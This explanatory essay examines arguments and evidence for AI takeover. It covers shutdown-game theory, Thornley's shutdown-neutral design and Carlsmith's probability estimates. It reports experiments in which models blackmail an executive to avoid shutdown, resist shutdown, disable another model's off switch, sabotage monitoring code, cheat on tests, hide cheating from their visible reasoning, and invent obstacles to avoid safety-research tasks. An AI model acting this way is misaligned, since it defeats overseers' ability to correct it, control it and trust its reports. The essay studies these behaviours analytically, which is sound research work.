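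Thornley gives four reasons why developers might fail to train such a value into an AI. They might reward the wrong behaviour, or the AI might learn the wrong lesson even if they reward the right behaviour. Developers can't check what the AI has learned. And the AI might start working against them partway through training.

Grace is more optimistic. People's values differ, so an AI doesn't have to match anyone's exactly to be acceptable. Some people worry that an AI's values will leave out something essential, such as people's dislike of boredom. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might do that, but an image generator trained on examples almost never does. The comparison is encouraging, but an image generator produces typical faces. A powerful optimiser would search for whatever scores highest on its learned values, which is where small errors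 in those values do the most harm.

Even an AI that valued human control might take it away. Suppose it values continued human control at 100 and thinks a rival AI has a 30% chance of ending that control. Seizing power for a year would cut the chance to 5%, and the AI counts the temporary loss of human control as −10. Leaving people in charge has an expected value of 70, while seizing power has an expected value of 85 (95 − 10), so the AI seizes power to protect human control. An AI with a strict rule against seizing power wouldn't do this, but people would then face the higher risk from the rival.

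### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

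Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A rational human who knows the value of the action will allow it only if it helps, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. In general, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

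where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The table uses the same stakes of 10 and −10, and varies the robot's confidence and how often the human makes the wrong choice.

| Robot's confidence that the action helps | Value of acting at once | Gain from waiting, human never wrong | Gain, human wrong 5% of the time | Gain, human wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
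| 60% | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |

If the human is never wrong, the robot loses nothing by waiting, but it also gains nothing if it is completely certain. If the human makes mistakes, the robot waits only when the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows what it has to do and the toddler doesn't.

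The size of the possible loss also matters. Suppose the robot is 99.9% confident that an action is worth 10, but sees a 0.1% chance of a disaster worth −1,000. Acting at once has an expected value of 8.99, while waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of about 9.44, even if the human is wrong 5% of the time. An AI that took the possibility of disaster seriously would have a reason to defer to fallible people even when it was almost sure of being right.

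Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes most mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as it gets better, and a correction means the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decision contains information, and the second is what it would lose if the switch went off at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that if the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

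But uncertainty doesn't last if the AI can learn. In the original game, the robot can learn only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources of information, a robot might disable its off switch, gather the information it needs and then decide. Designers could make the AI more uncertain than the evidence justifies. It would then defer more but do less good, and the loss grows with the number of actions available to it.

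People may also make mistakes because they lack information the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies players with incomplete information. For example, if a robot smells gas and wants to cut off the supply during dinner, an owner who smells nothing might stop it. Overruling one owner isn't a takeover, but an AI that was sure it understood humanity's interests, and repeatedly saw people get them wrong, would have the same reason to overrule everyone.

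The off-switch game's most important assumption is that the robot wants what is best for the human. Uncertainty about human wishes doesn't restrain an AI that only wants to make paperclips, because its goal doesn't depend on what humans want. The game therefore shows how to keep a well-meaning AI correctable, but developers still have to make the AI well-meaning.

### An AI with no preference about when it shuts down

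Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if the AI doesn't care about people. Developers would train it to have preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. It might prefer a future with more paperclips to one with fewer if it stops running on Tuesday in both. But if it stops on Tuesday in one and Friday in the other, it has no preference, no matter how many paperclips each contains. Thornley defines having no preference by behaviour, as choosing between the two futures at random.

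Having no preference is different from valuing both futures equally. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though you prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If the AI valued Tuesday and Friday equally, one extra paperclip on Friday would make it want to survive until then.

A capable AI knows that whatever it does, it might stop running at any of several times. Thornley proves that, under further conditions a competent agent should meet, the AI never gives anything up to change how likely it is to stop at each of those times. In Thornley's example, resisting shutdown takes one paperclip's worth of effort and makes a later shutdown much more likely, so such an AI would not resist.

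| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An AI that maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's AI instead compares the options separately for each possible shutdown time. In each case, allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip, so the AI allows it. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing can change the date of their death, and so still saves for retirement but spends nothing on living longer.

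The argument requires that resisting shutdown uses up something the AI could have used for its goal. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, but mentions an AI that happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. If there were several ways to shut the AI down, it would be unlikely to block them all by accident. This exception seems more serious when the danger is a takeover. The proposal removes the AI's reason to avoid shutdown, but the AI still has a reason to want resources. If seizing the world's power stations would let it make more paperclips no matter when it was shut down, it could seize them and leave people without a working off switch as a side effect.

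Thornley also admits that the AI would be reckless. Suppose it can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running the next day. Shutdown is 99% likely if it steals and 1% likely if it works honestly. Honest work therefore brings in $100 on average, and stealing about $3. But the AI compares the two options separately for each possible shutdown time, and stealing brings in $1 more in each comparison, so the AI steals. Thornley replies that people can shut it down and retrain it to dislike theft. That is a reasonable answer for mistakes people can undo, but not for one like releasing a dangerous virus.

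Another difficulty is that the AI might arrange in advance to resist shutdown only when running longer would earn it more. Suppose an AI with $2 is waiting for a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, it will run until late and earn nothing more. If it lands tails, people will probably shut it down early, but it will earn another $3 if they don't. Before the toss, the AI could build a robot to block early shutdown if the coin lands tails. The robot would raise the AI's average total among late shutdowns from $2.50 to $3.33 and leave its total for early shutdowns at $2, so the AI builds it. Thornley expects this to be rare, because the AI has to commit before it learns the result, and a large enough expense would deter it.

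John Wentworth and David Lorell object that agents with such gaps in their preferences make plainly bad choices. An agent could swap mint ice cream with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with a flavour it likes less than the one it started with. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems in reply, and Thornley says the AI can avoid this outcome by making a plan and sticking to it.

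Thorstad is more concerned about usefulness. He describes a game that lasts two steps unless the AI presses a button to extend it to five. An AI trained to be neutral between the two lengths chooses each half the time, even if it could collect far more coins in the longer game. Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax", and compares the AI's reasoning to that of someone who refuses to pay taxes because not paying would leave them richer whether or not they went to jail. The comparison is a little unfair, since the taxpayer wants to stay out of jail and Thornley's AI doesn't mind when it shuts down. But the user still loses the coins. Similarly, an AI that needed one more hour to finish a cure wouldn't make any effort to ask for it.

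It is also unclear whether developers can train large models this way. A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier version of the proposal, thought it would be hard and guessed that any absolute constraint of this kind would be crippling. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) reports partial success with four language models, which gave something up to influence their shutdown less often than models with ordinary fine-tuning did. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines Thornley's approach with the off-switch game, so that the AI also has to learn what people want.

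### Is the motive only an assumption?

All these designs rest on the assumption that developers have to remove the AI's motive to compete. Critics reply that nobody has shown it would have that motive in the first place. Grace distinguishes an agent that always does whatever maximises one utility function from a "weak pseudo-agent", which tends to bring about some result without taking every opportunity to do so. A system with a huge number of rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north", might tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't search for strange new ways to keep it tidy or rewrite itself to pursue tidiness more consistently.

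Grace imagines an economy full of such systems. One tries to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting like a good manager, but it doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate shoppers' brains. Buyers might prefer such a system, because if relentless optimisers go badly wrong whenever their goals are slightly off, they should also cause many smaller problems that put customers off. Employers likewise often prefer people who follow the rules to those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace accepts that companies will still build more goal-directed systems than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on others.

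Some theorists expect an AI with inconsistent preferences to repair them and so become more like a maximiser. Grace replies that repairs can fail. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular. We don't know how strong the pressure towards consistency is, or how much consistency a takeover requires.

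Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research for many years, argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He thinks people have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and that machines will lack it unless somebody builds it in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 interview with LeCun for the related claim that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless it is programmed to preserve itself. They answer with a remark by their co-author Stuart Russell that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. LeCun is probably right that a desire for dominance won't appear on its own, but instrumental convergence doesn't require one. The disagreement is over whether AI systems will persistently pursue goals large enough to make dominance useful.

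In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Milton Mueller (2025), who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, disputes both the motive and the means for AI takeover. Mueller argues that machines work towards aims people have set, don't become autonomous by getting better at calculation, and remain subject to physical limits. The argument about physical limits concerns what an AI could do, not what it would try to do. The argument about autonomy depends on what the word means. An agent that works all day without supervision is autonomous in one sense, and it can do a lot of unintended damage while pursuing an aim a person gave it. Mueller's objection is more persuasive against the idea that an AI will invent aims unrelated to its instructions or training.

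### Three ways a motive could appear anyway

Even if intelligence doesn't give an AI a motive to compete, commercial demand might. Companies want agents that can finish long projects, so the agents must get around obstacles and keep going after failures. These habits would also help with a takeover. But a builder can spend three years on a bridge without wanting anything from it afterwards, so this demand leads to an interest in permanent control only if companies also give agents jobs that never end.

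Training could also supply a motive. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* explains that in many setups, the model gets a single reward at the end, such as for a correct answer, and nothing for the steps along the way. If an agent has to make a program pass its tests, it earns the same reward for fixing the program as for secretly altering the tests, unless someone checks. Such training can therefore reinforce cheating, deception or acquiring extra computing power when these help within the episode, but it doesn't directly reward power that lasts beyond the episode. It therefore explains rule-breaking better than it explains ambition, unless the model generalises from seeking what helps in the current task to seeking what helps in any task.

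Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would produce selfish AI systems even if no one wanted them. He points out that natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads at different rates. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a less scrupulous company tells its AI not to get caught breaking it, the second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. AI systems that persuade people not to switch them off will also last longer.

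If 1% of AI agents have weak constraints, and companies copy those agents 5% more often than the rest in each generation, they will make up half of all agents after about 94 generations. Hendrycks notes that AI generations could be extremely short. But companies can't select for profit until they see the profits, which might take months however fast they can copy a program. And if inspectors withdraw one in ten of the weakly constrained agents in each generation, their share shrinks instead. The direction of selection depends on what people reward and punish. Dog breeders, for example, have selected for obedience for thousands of years.

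Selection can also favour an AI that has no goal of spreading, such as a chatbot that people enjoy using. If such systems gradually displaced human decisions, the result would look more like Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment than a takeover. Selection would lead to takeover only if the traits that help an AI win customers also made it willing to overpower them, which is close to what Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit. Hendrycks makes a good case that competition weakens constraints, but it is much less certain that it would produce this willingness.

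### Is one motivated system enough?

Even if most AI systems are harmless, there could still be one that isn't. If developers trained 10,000 systems independently and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wanting to take over, the chance of at least one such system would be 63%. If the 10,000 were instead 500 copies each of 20 designs, and each design had the same 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance would be 0.2%. But if one design did want to take over, all 500 of its copies would share that motive, and they might cooperate.

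A system with a motive to take over still has to get past everyone else. Suppose people and their AI guards have a 5% chance of noticing it each week. It would have about a 7% chance of staying hidden if it needed a year to prepare, and an 81% chance if it needed four weeks. A single motivated system is therefore most dangerous if it is far ahead of the others or can act very quickly. A system of ordinary ability would need help or a long run of luck.

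Harmless AIs might help a rogue one. An AI that carries out any task it receives will also carry out a rogue AI's tasks, if the rogue AI can pay for them or pass them off as a customer's. Systems that are merely indifferent to power won't defend people unless somebody asks them to. A harmless majority offers real protection only if it includes systems that watch for rogue behaviour, refuse to assist it and are capable enough to stop it.

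Keeping the guards capable enough may be the hardest part. Hendrycks warns that some developers may build altruistic AI and still lose to others who build less altruistic AI. If short horizons or neutrality about shutdown make an AI less useful, a developer who leaves out these traits may end up with the strongest system. Governments could require every developer to accept the same loss of performance, but the rule would have to apply to whichever developer was about to build the most powerful AI.

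## What tests on present models show about motive

Experiments can partly test whether present AI systems have a reason to act against people. Researchers can put a model in a situation where harming somebody would help it avoid replacement or reach its goal, then remove the threat or the goal and see whether it behaves differently. A difference shows that the model responds to that motive in that situation. It is harder to find out whether the model has the same motive in other situations.

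### Blackmail at an invented company

In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, the best-known experiment of this kind. Its researchers had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the emails reveal that an executive plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the shutdown.

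The researchers could switch two triggers on or off. One was a threat to replace the model with another system. The other was a conflict between the model's goal and the company's direction. For example, the model had instructions to promote American industry while the company was turning to international markets. With both triggers on, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. With both off, most models never blackmailed anyone, and two Gemini models did so at low rates. The result of this test therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the model has a motive, since nearly all the blackmail disappears without one.

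Some models chose blackmail when they faced only the threat of replacement. The forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* describes this as a hint of a self-preservation instinct, though it gives instruction as the probable cause. Anthropic also found that explicit instructions against such behaviour didn't reliably stop it.

In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests tests may understate how badly models would behave in real use. But the researchers didn't control which runs would seem real to the model, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

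### Shutdown before the work is finished

Thorstad reports that in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction brought its rate down to 2%.

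Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that this is much evidence about catastrophes. Nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept running. The experiment used a single task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from a single model.

A team at Google DeepMind then asked whether the models were trying to survive or only to finish their work. They ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each condition, and reported it in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*

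| What the model knew | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| The next request would shut it down before it could submit its answers | 7% |
| The same, and it had instructions to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, and shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and its developers would wipe it and install a newer model | 100% |
| Shutdown would come only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

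These figures aren't directly comparable with Palisade's, because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million such requests.

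The team concludes that ambiguous instructions are a simpler explanation than a survival drive. It regards the original behaviour as a sign that agents might cause accidents, and doesn't rule out a mild preference for staying on. The instructions in the second condition were hardly ambiguous, since they told the model to allow the shutdown, yet it still failed to comply in 16% of runs. But in 89% of those failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

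One reader objected that instrumental convergence never required a separate survival instinct. The reader argued that the models complied only because explicit instructions outweighed finishing the task, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. A reply distinguished protecting the current task from a general tendency toward self-preservation instilled by training. The objector thinks a more capable model needs only to notice that staying on helps with many tasks.

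The last row of the table supports the narrow version for these models, since the resistance disappears once the work is done. That result is much less reassuring about a model whose work never ends.

Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown, and their results are harder to explain by an assigned task. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model after a history of friendly exchanges between the two. Dawn Song, who led the work, told Fortune that the prompts didn't stress completing a task. Google DeepMind had found that the risk of a model scheming to preserve itself fell almost to nothing when prompts left out such language. Loyalty to a colleague is common in the human writing that models learn from, so imitation might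 explain the result without any plan for power. The behaviour could still be dangerous if companies use AI systems to guard one another.

### What researchers can learn from Nim Chimpsky

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, is repeating some of the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the 1970s, many researchers believed they were teaching apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe, for example, made the signs for "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement ended after the psychologist Herb Terrace went through recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

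Critics of research on AI scheming complain that it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as if they had human beliefs and desires. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and lied about being blind so that the worker would do it. People who retell the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing.

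Summerfield and colleagues also think that much of the alarm over these experiments comes from their menacing cover stories. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert and then let it learn that another was better, it might waver between them. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down faces the same kind of conflict, but only the shutdown experiment would get press coverage.

They criticise the blackmail study because its scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material. The experiment reproduces the assumptions behind many takeover models. Its world consists of a few emails, the useful actions are essentially blackmail or giving up, and the experimenter supplies the goal. A more open world would offer harmless alternatives, such as writing to the executive's boss, but also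 quieter ways of doing harm, so the 96% blackmail rate could be too high or too low as a guide to real offices.

The complaint about missing controls is weaker here, because Anthropic ran the scenario with and without the threat and the conflict. The comparison is good evidence that these cause the blackmail, but it can't show how often such situations arise or whether a model would create one.

Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but wouldn't break a rival's kneecaps at home. The comparison works for a chatbot writing fiction, but an agent with access to people's email accounts can do real harm if it mistakes an ordinary office for a fictional one. A researcher who worked on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a report on Google's models, argued in a reply to readers that if a few phrases are enough to set off misbehaviour,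 that is in effect a form of misalignment, because people will never manage to avoid every such phrase.

Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate the objection that a capacity for scheming is dangerous whether or not a model tends to use it. They reply that the danger is of a different order, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. They concede that AI's abilities are growing fast, whereas apes' abilities did not change, so researchers may sometimes have to publish before they have run every control, but they still think the field has put too much weight on speed.

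### Temptation in real code

The Gemini researchers addressed some of these problems with two kinds of test. In the first, an automated auditor simulated 17 workplace scenarios. The models misbehaved about 2–3% of the time, and up to 8% when the auditor tried to provoke them. In one scenario, a model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model. It sabotaged the work in 6.2% of runs, but in only 0.2% after the researchers removed a sentence about wiping its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned).

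This matches the pattern in Anthropic's study, but at a much lower rate. Removing a description of the model as "a powerful agentic AI" reduced sabotage further. The threat may therefore work partly by cueing the model to play a villain. The researchers report that Gemini often played along when it recognised a scenario as fictional.

The second kind of test used real tasks from Google's internal code, including work on software that monitors models for scheming. A model with misaligned goals would have a reason to weaken that software while appearing to do ordinary work. No Gemini model did so without special prompting. The researchers then tried ten versions of prompts that encouraged the model to act independently or reflect on its situation, without giving it a hidden goal. Only two versions led to scheming, and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Models schemed more when they also received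 a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models.

*AutoHoney*, another Google DeepMind study, placed similar temptations in four production codebases. Whether a model had a goal affected its rate of scheming more than which goal it had. The goals of promoting mechanical pencils, protecting the environment and funding libraries all led to substantial scheming. A stronger threat and a broader task also raised the rate, while urgency had little effect.

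This study may be the closest thing to an experimental test of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Models with very different goals interfered with the people and software that supervised them. This supports the claim that having a goal can lead a model to use harmful means. But the researchers supplied the goals, so the study provides little evidence about whether ordinary training would give a model one.

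Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a similar test of Google's newer model. They say the model did not sabotage safety monitoring when researchers gave it tempting opportunities, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

According to SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by OpenAI, the model completed 40% fewer tasks when researchers presented them as safety research than when they presented them as capabilities work. It invented obstacles and abandoned solutions that worked, and the gap grew during training.

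Covert sabotage of safety research could help a takeover regardless of why the model does it. But a comment published with the summary links the gap to ethical doubts in the model's reasoning, and a model trained to avoid questionable work could produce the same result without any interest in power. Researchers could test this by comparing how the model handles safety work that would restrict it with how it handles equally sensitive work that wouldn't.

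### Cheating that nobody requested

Evidence from ordinary use avoids the problem of contrived stories. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It leaves out tests designed to provoke such behaviour. METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests of what models can do, took 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and received two from companies that shared them anonymously.

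In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its authority and hid something, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. The list doesn't show how often such cases occur, because METR chose the most interesting ones from its own tests and depended on what companies disclosed.

Cheating can be very common when a task is hard enough. Wiblin quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task. METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to run small groups of agents without permission. It didn't think they could sustain this against a serious effort to shut it down.

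The agents in the most dramatic incidents also had modest aims. Those that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 wanted the solutions to a test, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains. A month earlier, agents had left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that they used it mainly to share answers and help one another finish a web-search task.

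*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) suggests how such behaviour spreads in groups of agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so the honest choice was to report the fault or submit code that failed. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents running on six leading commercial models.

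When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of agents cheated after seeing one. In a version where the record didn't show whether the cheat had succeeded, a warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of agents who cheated from 54 in 84 to 18.

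Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. So not all capable models have the tendency to cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

How long the effect lasted matters for the question of motive. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

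An agent with a lasting aim would try to carry it from one problem to the next. These agents seem to have picked up an idea of what was acceptable during a conversation and mostly lost it when the conversation ended. That makes a long-term plot less likely, but it also means a group of agents could misbehave together without any of them planning it.

### Telling task-gaming from a bid for control

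Gaming a task and seeking control can look the same during the task, but researchers could tell them apart by making them conflict. For example, they could let an agent either finish its job with a score of 10, or spend some of its time gaining permanent access to another computer and finish with 8. The access wouldn't help with the job, so an agent that only games its task would have no reason to take it. If an agent gave up part of its score for the access, without any prompt suggesting the idea, it would show an interest in something that outlasts the task.

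A single result of that kind could be a mistake or role-play. The evidence would be much stronger if fresh copies made the same choice under different wordings, did so more often when they were likely to succeed, and hid it from people who could stop them. The Gemini researchers also regard unprompted sabotage by a model in real code as strong evidence of misalignment.

When judging motive, a test's design matters more than how dramatic the model's behaviour is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a lasting motive for control. If a model with that motive would blackmail the executive in 90% of runs, and one without it that was playing along with the story would do so in 80%, one case of blackmail raises the 10% to only 11%. Now suppose that, in another test, the model faces shutdown after finishing its work. If a model with the motive would resist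 half the time, and one without it 1% of the time, one case of resistance raises the 10% to 85%.

Compliance is weaker evidence than resistance. With the same numbers, one case of compliance lowers the probability that the model has the motive from 10% to about 5%. If the model hides its motive well enough to resist in only 5% of tests, one case of compliance lowers the probability to 9.6%. Running the test a thousand times would expose that model, but not one that recognised every test and always complied.

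Reading a model's written reasoning is one way round this problem, as long as training doesn't teach the model to leave things out. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on a small training run in which the model's visible reasoning affected its reward. During the run, the share of the model's cheating that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% less common. The run wasn't part of any released model, and nothing in it suggests a plan to gain power. But a developer who trained a model this way and then searched its reasoning for such a plan could be falsely reassured.

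## How much each assumption moves the overall probability

Experiments on present models can change our estimate of whether an AI would want control, but a takeover also requires that such AI exists, that people deploy it and that nobody stops it. In 2021, Carlsmith gave a probability for each of the six premises in the takeover argument. Each one is the chance that the premise holds by 2070 if all the earlier premises do:

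0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith rounds this to 5%. The first five premises, which cover takeover alone, give 5.4%.

He calls these numbers unstable. The overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the rest unchanged gives 9.9%, so growing confidence that such AI is coming could explain most of the increase, although other revisions could explain it equally well.

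### Changing one premise at a time

Only the first column of numbers below comes from Carlsmith. We calculated the rest by changing one premise and keeping the other five at his values.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if it is 10 points lower | Total if it is 10 points higher | Total if it is certain | Total if it is only 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
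| Incentives | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 12.8% | 1.3% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 12.8% | 1.3% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at the 100% limit) | 5.4% | 0.5% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment move the total most in three of the four comparisons, because they start with the lowest probabilities. A ten-point change moves the total by a quarter when a premise starts at 40%, but by an eighth when it starts at 80%. In the last column the order reverses, and the premise Carlsmith considered most secure has the largest effect. Halving any premise's probability halves the total, so the practical importance of each premise depends on how far a reasonable person might move its probability.

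The assumption about alignment difficulty could move the overall probability a long way. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power under any circumstances. He is much less sure how hard it is to build one that won't seek power in the situations it actually meets. A dangerous AI might deceive its developers into deploying it, but he regards this as fairly specific behaviour that people will be watching for.

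### Where reach, motive and fixed rules enter

The assumption about an AI's reach mainly affects the probability of disempowerment. Carlsmith gave the disempowerment premise only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from humanity losing control. An AI that outperforms the best individual workers may not outperform the best human organisations, especially if those organisations have trustworthy AI of their own. If limited reach cut the 40% to 4%, the overall probability would be 0.5%.

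Motive affects two premises. Thorstad points out that the leading arguments for both alignment difficulty and power-seeking rely on instrumental convergence. Alignment is supposed to be hard because it is difficult to find useful goals that power wouldn't help with. Doubt about instrumental convergence is therefore a reason to lower both probabilities. Halving both cuts the overall probability to 1.3%, while treating both as certain raises it to 19.8%. If doubts about motive affect both premises equally, motive can move the overall probability further than reach can, in either direction. The effects may not be equal, because an AI that is hard to align could still have short-term or modest goals.

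The rule-bound assumption has its largest effect on the estimated chance that people correct failures. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first and people to respond with product recalls, new laws or international agreements. Nuclear accidents, for example, led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments still haven't solved climate change. Corrections can also be superficial, because penalising an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect.

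Suppose the 40% for disempowerment combines an 80% chance of disempowerment if nobody changes the rules with a 50% chance that people change them in time. The total would double to 10.3% if people never changed the rules, and fall to 1.0% if they had a 90% chance of changing them in time. A model with fixed rules leaves out this range, as well as rule changes that help the AI, such as a government removing human approval from military decisions.

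The closed-world assumption here is that takeover happens only if every listed premise holds. Carlsmith notes that people might deploy a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without strong incentives, or that a less sophisticated AI than the argument describes might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, an adjustment he calls especially unprincipled.

### Too many steps, and steps that move together

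Splitting an argument into steps can make its conclusion look less likely than it is. Somebody who is reluctant to put any claim above 90% will give a three-step argument at most 73%, a six-step argument 53% and a ten-step argument 35%, even if every step is nearly certain. Combining steps can make the conclusion look too likely, because it's easier to overlook how many things have to happen.

To test whether the number of premises affected his estimate, Carlsmith reduced the argument from six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Both versions gave a total of about 5%. This is mildly reassuring, but he had already spent a long time with the six-premise version and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

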